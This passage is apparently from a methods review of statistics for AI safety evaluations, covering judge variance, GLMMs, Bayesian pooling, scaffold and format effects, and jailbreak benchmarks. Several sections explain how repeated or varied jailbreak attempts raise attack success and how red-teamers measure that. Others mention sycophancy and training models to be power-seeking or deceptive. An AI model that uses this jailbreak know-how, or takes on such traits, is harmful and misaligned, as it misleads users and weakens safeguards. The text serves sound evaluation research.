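For the complete table above, REML gives the same components as the hand calculation. REML is more useful when cells are missing, as when Gringras had to exclude one model's sycophancy records. The sums of squares for different factors then overlap, and the ANOVA result depends on the order in which the analyst enters the factors. A mixed model fitted by REML uses the available scores and weights them by how much information they provide. It doesn't correct for scores that are missing for reasons related to their values. If a judge fails mostly on long, harmful responses, the remaining scores overstate the system's safety.

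Messing fits a model with main effects for items, prompts, temperature and judges, and their pairwise interactions. The model assumes that the random effects are independent and that interactions among three or more factors are small enough to treat as noise. Some three-way interactions, such as the one between item, temperature and judge, were statistically significant but too small to matter. In simulations that broke the assumptions, the estimates were off by at most 9%.

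Messing treats judges as fixed, so the model has no random judge component. The formula for the average instead uses the spread of the tested judges, which is the average squared distance of each judge from the panel's mean. For the worked table, this is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67, compared with 3.67 for the random component. The lower figure is accurate for these three judges but tends to understate how much a new judge would differ from them.

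*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim) uses a larger random-effects model to study how far language models' ratings of school lessons diverged from measures of what the pupils learned. Hardy and Kim crossed 16 models with several prompt families, the rating tasks and the lesson transcripts. These four factors produce four main effects, six two-way and four three-way interactions, and one four-way interaction that they could not separate from noise. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Switching to another model or prompt would therefore have done little to reduce the error, which the average error alone could not have shown.

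### Logistic models for pass/fail scores

Most safety scores are binary, since the grader either flags a response or does not. A linear model can predict impossible rates, such as −2%, and it assumes that a stricter judge adds the same number of percentage points to every system's unsafe rate. That assumption is implausible near 0% and 100%. A judge that raises one system's unsafe rate from 50% to 67% is unlikely to raise another's from 1% to 18%.

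Logistic models work with log-odds instead, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of an unsafe verdict:

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + system + item + judge + interactions

On the log-odds scale, an increase of 0.7 raises a rate of 50% to about 67% and a rate of 1% to about 2%. Adding random effects for items or judges to a logistic regression makes it a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM).

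A factor's share of the variance can depend on the scale, so shares on the log-odds and percentage scales are not interchangeable. When Messing re-estimated the MMLU results with a logistic model, the share from items hardly changed (71.4%, compared with 72.2% for variation within subject categories in the linear model). The share from all terms involving the prompt more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.1%, though items remained by far the largest source.

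Analysts also differ in how they treat the chance element in each pass/fail result. Stanford AIMS Lab defines an idealised reliability on the log-odds scale that leaves it out, while another convention adds a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29, for it. If the item component is 4 and the judge component is 1, items account for 80% of the variance and judges for 20% without the extra term. With it, items account for 48%, judges for 12% and chance for 40%. The ratio of items to judges stays the same, so it is safer to compare two studies by that ratio than by the percentages.

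### NIST AI 800-3 and its two definitions of accuracy

NIST's February 2026 technical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) applies a GLMM to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The GLMM estimates an underlying capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question.

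If a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, its benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the benchmark's questions, and its generalized accuracy is the average over the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalized accuracy, so the two need different error bars.

If 100 questions have probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the variance between questions is 0.083 and the average variance within a question is 0.167. With one answer per question, the standard error is 4.1 pp for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 pp for generalized accuracy. With ten answers per question, these fall to 1.3 and 3.2 pp. Even more answers per question would bring the standard error for benchmark accuracy close to zero, but the standard error for generalized accuracy could not fall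 below 2.9 pp without new questions.

NIST found that the GLMM and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMM's intervals were narrower. This is because the GLMM makes additional assumptions, typically that question difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. The model provides some ways to check these assumptions, but the narrower intervals are trustworthy only if the model describes the data well.

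Separating the variance between questions from the variance within them is also useful on its own, because it shows how much repeating questions would help. In one comparison, models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the penguin task, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help less on that task than on "Formal Fallacies".

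NIST's difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Evaluators who choose "easy" and "hard" safety items by intuition should expect similar mismatches. The three benchmarks have answer keys, so the variance split has no separate component for a judge. Evaluators have to add one to use this approach for judge-graded safety scores.

### Bayesian hierarchical models and HiBayES

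A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has developed a framework and software package for this purpose. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as a way to analyse evaluations with nested data, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They recommend it especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per group.

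The main benefit for small groups is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose unsafe rates in different hazard categories average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 pp, and three of the ten items in one category produced unsafe responses. The category's raw rate is 30%, but the sampling variance with ten items is about 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009, much larger than the variance between categories, 0.05² = 0.0025. The category's own result therefore gets a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.009), or 22%, and the pooled estimate is 10% + 0.22 × 20 pp, or about 14%. With 100 items and the same raw rate, the weight would be 74% and the estimate about 25%.

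Pooling makes extreme results from small groups less misleading on average. It also makes a dangerous category with few items look safer than its raw score suggests, so a safety report should give the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates.

With large samples, pooling changes very little. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and their Bayesian model gave 95% intervals of 44–49% and 83–85%. Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost the same, at 44–50% and 83–85%. The paper describes the ordinary standard errors as much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but a 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so the two are not comparable. The Bayesian model did change the overall score, placing it midway between the two subject areas. A simple average over all items gives about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning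 items as coding items. Averaging the two areas equally would also give the midpoint, so the change comes mainly from how the areas are weighted.

Repeated attempts at the same task need more careful modelling. Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. A simple binomial model does not fit this pattern because it assumes one success rate for all tasks of a given type. The researchers propose a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution.

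Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can make the standard error much too small. Suppose a model attempts each of 165 tasks ten times, always succeeding on half of the tasks and always failing on the other half. Treating the 1,650 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points (pp). But the repeats add no information, so the real sample size is 165 and the standard error is 3.9 pp. A safety test would have the same problem if an attack nearly always worked on some requests and never on others.

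Priors matter most for the variance components. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its weight on between-area standard deviations below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two estimated scores imply a standard deviation of about 1.3. The prior has little effect on the scores for each area because they are based on thousands of items. With only two areas, however, it will pull the estimated variance between them well below what the data suggest. The analysis is therefore worth repeating with a wider prior before ranking factors by variance.

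Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equally well if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. Under this rule, a model tested on only a handful of items could count as equivalent to many others because its interval is so wide. It is better to choose a margin in advance and check whether the whole interval for the difference between the models lies inside it, as Gringras planned to do with a margin of ±2 percentage points.

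Both Bayesian and frequentist methods are defensible. *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of related work on the UK AI Security Institute's website, acknowledges that other approaches are possible and justifies the Bayesian one by how it handles noisy or limited data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a statistics tool that takes a frequentist approach and uses no priors for most purposes. The paper concedes that one of its recommended intervals favours Bayesian methods. It considers the disagreement less important than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty or analysing raw judge scores as if they were correct.

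### AISI's models for graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies the same Bayesian approach to graders, estimating the quality of the systems and the habits of the graders in one analysis. For scores from 1 to 10, it uses an ordered logistic model, which assumes that each score reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide that scale into ten intervals, so a position between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a score of 4. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

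The position on the hidden scale depends on the grader, the system that wrote the response, the item, and the interaction between grader and item:

position = overall level + grader + system + item + grader × item

A positive grader effect means that the grader generally gives higher scores. A grader × item effect means that the grader scores a particular item differently. A grader × system effect can show that an automated grader favours responses from its own model family. When there are several human and automated graders, the statistical model can treat them as two groups, each with its own average and spread. It can then estimate whether automated graders differ from humans in general and how each grader differs from its group.

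Accounting for each grader's average strictness helps to explain disagreement that a single agreement statistic cannot. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed. Removing each grader's average strictness raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how strictly the graders scored.

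The worked table shows the same pattern. Adding 2 to judge A's scores and subtracting 2 from judge C's gives (3, 1, 2), (3, 5, 4), (6, 5, 7) and (8, 9, 7), which reduces the largest difference between judges on any item from 5 points to 2. Recalibrating the judges could therefore remove most of this disagreement. If the disagreement came mainly from the interaction, no fixed adjustment would help, and someone would have to examine the disputed items.

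All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated. The examples show that the models can recover patterns the researchers built in, but they provide no evidence about how strict or biased real judges are.

### The generalizability coefficient

A standard error shows how precisely evaluators have measured one system. When they want to compare systems, they also need to know whether the error is small relative to the differences between them. For systems crossed with N items and J judges, the generalizability coefficient is:

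G = system component / (system component + system–item interaction / N + system–judge interaction / J + remainder / (N × J))

This formula omits the judges' overall strictness and the items' overall difficulty. Both shift all systems' scores equally, so only interactions and noise can change the ranking.

Suppose the four rows of the worked table are systems, and each number is a judge's average score for that system on one fixed set of items. The system component is then 6.22, and the remainder of 1.33 contains the system–judge interaction. With one judge, G = 6.22 / (6.22 + 1.33) = 0.82. With three judges, G = 6.22 / (6.22 + 0.44) = 0.93.

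These values would be far too optimistic for deciding whether a system's score lies below a fixed safety threshold, because a strict judge could push a system over the threshold without changing its rank. The coefficient for such absolute decisions, often written Φ, adds the judge component to the error and is 0.55 with one judge and 0.79 with three. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the name "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio that includes item difficulty in the denominator, which is closer to the absolute version. Comparing coefficients from two papers therefore requires checking the formula as well as the name.

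G also depends on which systems the evaluators included. If the system component were 0.62 instead of 6.22, G with three judges would fall from 0.93 to 0.58, even though the judges were just as consistent. A high G on a set of systems that ranges from unprotected models to heavily safeguarded ones does not show that the benchmark can distinguish between two leading products.

### How variance estimates mislead

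Three judges are enough to show that judges differ, but too few to measure by how much. If the judges in the worked table are a random sample from a normally distributed population, the estimated judge variance component of 3.67 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.75 to 158, even though the variance on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot exceed 25. With ten judges, the interval for the mean square would run from about half to just over three times the estimate. Adding items does not solve this problem. When a factor has only two or three levels, it is usually more informative to publish the score for each level and treat the variance component as a rough indication.

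Estimates of small components can also be negative, even though a variance cannot be. If the judges' mean square in the table were 1.00, their estimated component would be (1.00 − 1.33) / 4 = −0.08. Sampling error often causes this. With four items and three equally strict judges, the estimate would be negative 58% of the time. Most mixed-model software reports zero instead, so a reported zero means that the experiment did not detect an effect. This is weak evidence that the effect is absent when the factor has few levels. Bayesian models use a prior that rules out negative values, but the estimate then depends partly on that prior.

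The choice of levels can change the ranking. With only judges A and B from the worked table, judges account for 16% of the variance in single scores. With only A and C, they account for 57% and overtake the items. Messing checked for this in the safety data by leaving out one judge at a time. Terms involving judges together accounted for 73% of the variance with the full panel and between 68% and 83% with one judge missing, so the conclusion did not depend on a single outlier. Messing's MMLU data were much more sensitive to a bad prompt. The share from prompts was 2.7% with four valid wordings, but would have been 70% with a fifth that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter.

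Every variance component on the percentage scale shrinks as rates approach 0% or 100%. The variance of a pass/fail score is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.0099 at 1%. For very safe systems, judges may look more consistent only because they have almost nothing to flag. Such scores also contain little information about differences between systems. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the reliability at a particular level of performance as 1 − 1 / (I × σ²), where σ² is the variance between systems on the log-odds scale and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over the items. With 100 equally difficult items and σ² = 1, reliability is 0.96 for a system with a 50% unsafe rate, 0.79 at 5%, and approximately zero at 1%. An average reliability for the whole benchmark would hide how low it is for the safest systems.

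A large gap between scores can account for a small share of variance. Suppose two prompts give unsafe rates of 45% and 55% on the same large set of items. The gap is 10 pp, but eta squared is only 0.05² / 0.25 = 1%, because individual pass/fail scores vary so much. The 1% greatly understates how much the choice of prompt matters for an average over thousands of items.

A range also tends to grow with the number of levels tested. If rates vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 3 pp, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 3.4 pp for two wordings and 9.2 pp for ten. A study that tested ten wordings will usually report a wider range than one that tested two, even if the models were equally sensitive to wording.

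## Measuring the effect of the elicitation method

In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that the institutes traced the difference to how their software read the answers and to limits on output length. They had not set out to study these settings, but other experiments have deliberately varied parts of the elicitation method, such as the answer format and the number of attempts an attacker makes.

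### Multiple-choice and open answers

Three of the four safety benchmarks in Gringras's main study are multiple-choice, but chatbot users mostly ask open questions. To measure the effect of this difference, Gringras prepared 220 items in both formats and gave both versions to five models. The table shows the share of safe answers, or of correct answers for the two non-safety control tests.

| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
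|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Models looked safer with open-ended answers on all three safety tests. On the sycophancy test, this may be because the multiple-choice version shows the model the answer the user would like to hear, while the open-ended version makes it state a view in its own words. Gringras did not test this explanation. The gap between the two formats ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus 4.6, enough to change which of them ranks first.

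On MMLU, the options probably help because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. Part of the gap between the two formats arose because three of the open questions still referred to answer options that had been removed. Leaving out these questions reduced the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 pp.

These differences also reflect a change of grader. Software compared the letter of each multiple-choice answer with a key, while a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open answers with separate instructions for each test. If the judge is more lenient than the key, open answers will look safer even when the tested model's behaviour is the same.

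Gringras offers several checks on this, but they are weaker than they look:

- A judge that was equally lenient everywhere would have raised the MMLU score, which fell. However, the judge had different instructions for each test, so it could have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about MMLU.
- The facts test showed almost no gap, but it has only ten items, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 pp.
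- A language model reviewed 30 open BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. Finding no errors in 30 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, twice the size of the BBQ gap.

Judge error is a less likely explanation for the sycophancy gap, because the judge would have to wrongly pass about one answer in five. Gringras recommends a blinded human re-score, which would help settle the question. Having the same judge grade the multiple-choice answers, written out as sentences, would also help, because the format would change while the grader stayed the same.

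*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* originally reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 pp, with 83.0% for multiple choice and 99.2% for open answers. The later paper reports 94.3% for multiple choice and the same score for open answers, which reduces the gap by more than two thirds, to 4.9 pp. The sycophancy figures are the same in both versions.

### Scaffolds

For Gringras's main study, the table gives the share of safe answers for direct calls and the change under each of the three scaffolds. The changes for individual benchmarks use only items with a usable result in both configurations.

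| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9% | −0.8 pp | −0.8 pp | −7.3 pp |
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 pp | −7.6 pp | −8.3 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 pp | +4.1 pp | −19.3 pp |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 pp | +2.1 pp | +0.2 pp |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 pp | −0.5 pp | +6.7 pp |

The 90% intervals for the pooled change under the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds lie entirely within Gringras's preregistered margin of ±2 pp, so both count as equivalent to a direct call. Map-reduce is clearly worse. Its 95% interval runs from −8.1 to −6.4 pp, or roughly one additional unsafe answer for every 14 items.

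The equivalence holds on only some benchmarks. ReAct stayed within the margin on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, but the multi-agent scaffold did so only on XSTest and OR-Bench. The multi-agent scaffold lost 7.6 pp on BBQ, and gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of this loss in the pooled result. Pooling also gives more weight to benchmarks with more items. If all four counted equally, the loss under map-reduce would be about 5 pp instead of 7.3.

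The multi-agent result on BBQ may be due to the critic, which looks for bias, leading the model to abandon correct answers. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, and for the rest the correct answer is that it can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy rose slightly on items whose passage lacked the answer, from 96.8% to 98.6%, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on items whose passage contained it.

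The follow-up experiment, which used three chains of review instructions ranging from mild to forceful, supports this. Compared with a direct call, the mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 pp for every model, while the most forceful one lowered it for all six, by 2.3 to 22.0 pp. A forceful check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 pp. The extra calls may have an effect of their own, since even the mildest chain raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score from 69.0% to 79.3%.

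### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose an item describes two people, asks which of them broke a window, and offers three options: the first person, the second person, or "the passage does not say". Map-reduce handles the item in three steps:

1. The model reads the whole item and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Separate calls, the workers, answer the sub-questions. Each worker sees only its own sub-question.
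3. A final call, the reducer, reads the original item with its options, together with the workers' answers, and picks an option.

A worker that doesn't know "the passage does not say" is an option may name one of the two people, and the reducer may then give the same answer. Gringras recorded the calls in 150 runs to see which ones included the answer options. Half of the calls in the first step contained markers such as "(A)", but only 8 of the 423 worker calls did.

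Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the loss by adding them to every worker's prompt and running 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models. Direct calls had produced 854 safe answers out of 1,000, and the original map-reduce had produced 681. Restoring the options raised that to 784, recovering about 60% of the loss. The recovery was 91% for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account, so the 60% doesn't isolate the effect of the missing options.

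Two other comparisons make it unlikely that the number of calls or the amount of reasoning explains the loss. In the format experiment, half of the responses came from a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers. It produced 772 safe or correct multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, as many as direct calls. In another test, Gringras asked five models to reason at length before answering, with the answer options visible. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30.0 pp on the same items.

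Removing the options lowers BBQ scores under map-reduce, even though open BBQ questions scored 99.2% in the format experiment. The two setups grade different outputs. In the format experiment, the judge graded the open answer itself. Under map-reduce, the workers' open answers feed into a multiple-choice decision, and the software grades only the final letter.

### Why the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance

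Gringras estimates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. These are eta-squared values for single pass/fail scores, so even a large difference in safe rates explains only a small share of the variance. The pooled safe rates for the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, while a pass/fail score with a mean of 74% has a variance of 0.19. The ratio is about 0.5%, even though map-reduce turns a safe answer into an unsafe one in one of every 14 items.

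The benchmark accounts for a larger share of the variance mostly because the four benchmarks define a safe answer so differently. Direct calls scored 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. If the four benchmarks had been similarly difficult, the benchmark's share would have been much smaller. The comparison therefore does not show that scaffolds are unimportant, and the 7.3 pp effect is more relevant to a developer who plans to deploy map-reduce. This breakdown does not include response format because Gringras studied it in a separate experiment.

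### Repeated attempts

Attacks can be repeated, unlike a fixed format. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts give 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows:

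| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time and gets one attempt per request will score 2%. One that works only 1% of the time will score about 60% if it gets 90 attempts, though it is half as effective per attempt. To tell which attack is better, researchers have to compare them at the same number of attempts.

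The formula applies to one request at a time. When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into it overestimates the share of requests that repeated attempts will break. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on one request in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 90 attempts on each request will break about 60% of requests. The attempts will actually break nearly all of the vulnerable tenth and none of the others, which is about 10% of requests.

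Attempts may also depend on one another. In some attacks, a second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request, so later attempts can be better than the first. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested such an attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using one, two or three rounds. The strongest version succeeded on 24% of requests with one round and 69% with three. Three independent rounds with a 24% chance each would have reached only 56%. Measuring the success rate at the number of attempts that matters is therefore safer than extrapolating from one attempt.

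### Variant Sensitivity and Union Coverage

Most attacks also have settings of their own, such as a template or the number of examples in the prompt. Maple and colleagues object to the common practice of publishing only the success rate of the best configuration. They propose two additional measures:

Variant Sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

Union Coverage = requests on which at least one configuration succeeds / all requests

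Suppose an attack has three configurations and evaluators try each one on the same ten requests. The first succeeds on requests 1 to 4, the second on requests 3 to 6 and the third only on request 7. The success rates are 40%, 40% and 10%, with a mean of 30%. Variant Sensitivity is (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25, and Union Coverage is 70%, because for seven of the ten requests, at least one configuration succeeds.

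Maple and colleagues applied these measures to two classes of attack, using 100 requests and small open models. The rewriting attack had nine configurations (three templates, each at three lengths), and the attack that encodes the request had 36.

| Attack class and model | Best | Mean | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
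| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Reporting only the best configuration's success rate can overstate how well an attack typically works and understate how many requests it can break. For the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, the best rate is five times the average across configurations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best rate is only 17%, but for 43% of requests at least one configuration worked.

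Variant Sensitivity depends heavily on which configurations are included. On Mistral-7B, 20 of the 36 encoding configurations succeeded on at most 2% of requests. Leaving them out would raise the mean to 35% and lower Variant Sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.56, even though the model and the best attack would be the same. The measure is comparable across papers only if they use the same configurations.

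Union Coverage can only grow as researchers add configurations, and each one gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. Chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the best rate and the union, which Maple and colleagues interpret as a sign that different configurations break different requests. In the three-round runs on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If these successes were independent, at least one template would work on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93% of requests, slightly more than the 88% observed. Running the best template three times would show how much of the extra coverage comes from trying again.

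### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

To compare attacks across systems, evaluators need to give each system the same requests with and without the attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this for eight open-weight systems in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They selected 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy. They gave each system the plain prompts first, then versions transformed with known attacks, with one message per conversation. They implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the automated graders could not handle it properly. Several language-model judges, calibrated against human labels, graded the responses.

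The systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the attacked ones. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is the benchmark's "resilience gap". The gap was about 21 percentage points for the three systems with up to 31 billion parameters. If all eight systems count equally, the average gap for the five larger ones must have been close to zero.

Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have refused because they recognised the typical style of an attack, or they may have failed to understand the transformed request. The judges could also have graded the two kinds of response differently. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since an unsafe rate of 11% on 264 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

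The 18.65% is an average over 11 attacks. Someone who tried all of them would succeed on at least as many requests as with the best single attack, and probably on considerably more than 18.65%. The 11.08% is specific to these prompts, which the team chose partly by how several systems responded to them, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers.

Maple and colleagues describe the MLCommons release as both a design study and a set of results. By running the whole procedure, they found, for example, that the judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. They plan to improve the human labelling, add systems and attacks, and reduce the margins of error in version 1.1. Because the release was meant partly as a design study and covers few systems, its results are better evidence about how to build such a benchmark than about the exact effect of attacks.

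### Automated auditors

In the experiments so far, the evaluators supplied the requests, even if an attack then transformed them. An automated auditor is a language model that conducts the whole test conversation. It receives a short description of a scenario, writes the user's messages and reacts to the replies. A judge then grades the transcript. Two auditors may therefore ask the same system quite different questions, so the auditor is part of the elicitation method.

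Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much the auditor matters. Their study was meant for organisations that want to compare models but have no suitable safety benchmark in their language, such as a Norwegian public agency. They varied the target (the model under test), the auditor and the judge, using models from 4 to 122 billion parameters. Half of the targets were altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests. Each combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios and received a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour.

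With capable auditors and judges, the scores separated normal targets from altered ones well. The researchers then calculated partial eta squared for each factor, first with local models only and then with GPT-5 as an additional auditor and judge. Because partial values do not add up to 100%, the table also shows them as approximate shares of total variance.

| Factor | Partial eta squared, local models | Approximate share | Partial eta squared, with GPT-5 | Approximate share |
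|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 39% | 0.46 | 31% |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 14% | 0.39 | 24% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 12% | 0.18 | 8% |
| Everything else | – | 36% | – | 37% |

The conversion calculates a factor's sum of squares by multiplying the residual sum of squares by η² / (1 − η²), where η² is the factor's partial eta squared. The result is approximate because the factors overlap. The researchers never used an auditor or judge less capable than the target, so larger targets had larger auditors on average.

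The target had the largest effect in both analyses. With local models only, the intervals for the auditor and the judge overlapped, so it is unclear which of the two matters more. Adding GPT-5 increased the auditor's effect, because stronger auditors obtained lower safety scores from both normal and altered targets.

When evaluators compare two targets, some of the judge's effect should cancel, since a strict judge lowers both scores. Gautam and colleagues argue that the auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way. For example, two models might score 95 and 93 with a gentle auditor but 85 and 50 with a more forceful one that finds a weakness in the second model. The researchers did not measure how much of the judge's effect cancels, so this difference between judge and auditor is less certain than the raw effects. Because the auditor may change the comparison, evaluators have good reason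 to report which one they used and, where possible, to repeat the comparison with a second.

Their conclusion that ten runs make the scores stable to within about one point is too optimistic. They compared the averages of smaller groups of runs with the average of all ten, and for normal targets the typical difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. But any group of nine contains most of the full set, and this overlap alone should shrink the difference by a factor of nine, almost exactly the drop they found. If single runs are independent and vary as much as these figures imply, the average of ten runs still has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

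### Prompting and training

Evaluators can also change the model's instructions or the model itself, for example to test whether making a model more power-seeking also makes it more deceptive. The result may depend on how they make it more power-seeking.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared four ways to strengthen each of 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation and spitefulness:

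- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait;
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate 50 examples;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a judge scores highly for the trait.

The study used three models, though not every method with every model, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was followed by measurements of the target trait and the side effects on the other 23 traits. On average, the side effects were about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait.

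The pattern of side effects depended on the method. The side effects of fine-tuning one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those of fine-tuning the other models. Within the same model, the side effects of fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.58 with those of system prompts and 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. For examples in the prompt, the correlation with fine-tuning was 0.67 on a model without chat training but only 0.16 on the chat version of the same model. Anyone claiming that one trait brings another with it should therefore name the method, and a test with a system prompt is only a rough guide to what training would do.

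Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so part of the apparent difference between methods could be random variation between runs. Results correlated at 0.71 across models, which limits how large that part can be, because very noisy results would not agree so closely. A rough correction for noise, based on this agreement, would raise the correlation between the two training methods from 0.42 to somewhat below 0.7. The methods still seem to differ, and repeating at least some combinations would show by how much.

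In 24 of the 240 runs, the method did not noticeably strengthen the trait it targeted, and the researchers left these runs out of the comparison. Leaving them out is reasonable when studying side effects, but such failures matter in a safety test. If one attempt in ten fails when researchers target the trait directly, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model cannot behave in a certain way.

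### Typical behaviour or the worst obtainable

Researchers disagree about what to do with the spread in results between elicitation methods. Messing treats differences between equivalent prompt wordings as measurement error that evaluators should average out. Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use Union Coverage to decide what to fix, since an attacker needs only one configuration that works. Gringras wants developers to test the combination of model, prompt and scaffold they intend to deploy.

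These recommendations suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Evaluators who want to know how a system typically behaves can treat the spread in results between equivalent wordings as error. But the spread is useful for finding the worst behaviour that somebody could obtain, because averaging would hide the methods that produce it.

| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
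| How often will ordinary users get an unsafe answer? | Average over equivalent wordings, weighted by how people use the system |
| How safe is a product that uses a particular scaffold? | Score in that scaffold |
| How many harmful requests can an attacker with a given budget get through? | Share of requests that succeed at least once within that budget |
| Can the model perform a dangerous task at all? | Best result from any method, confirmed in a new test |

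An average is useful only if it describes conditions that someone will encounter. The mean across the 36 encoding configurations is 15.9% on Mistral-7B, but most attackers would switch to a setting that works after a few failures. Likewise, the average of the multiple-choice and open scores for sycophancy is 43.5%, which describes neither format.

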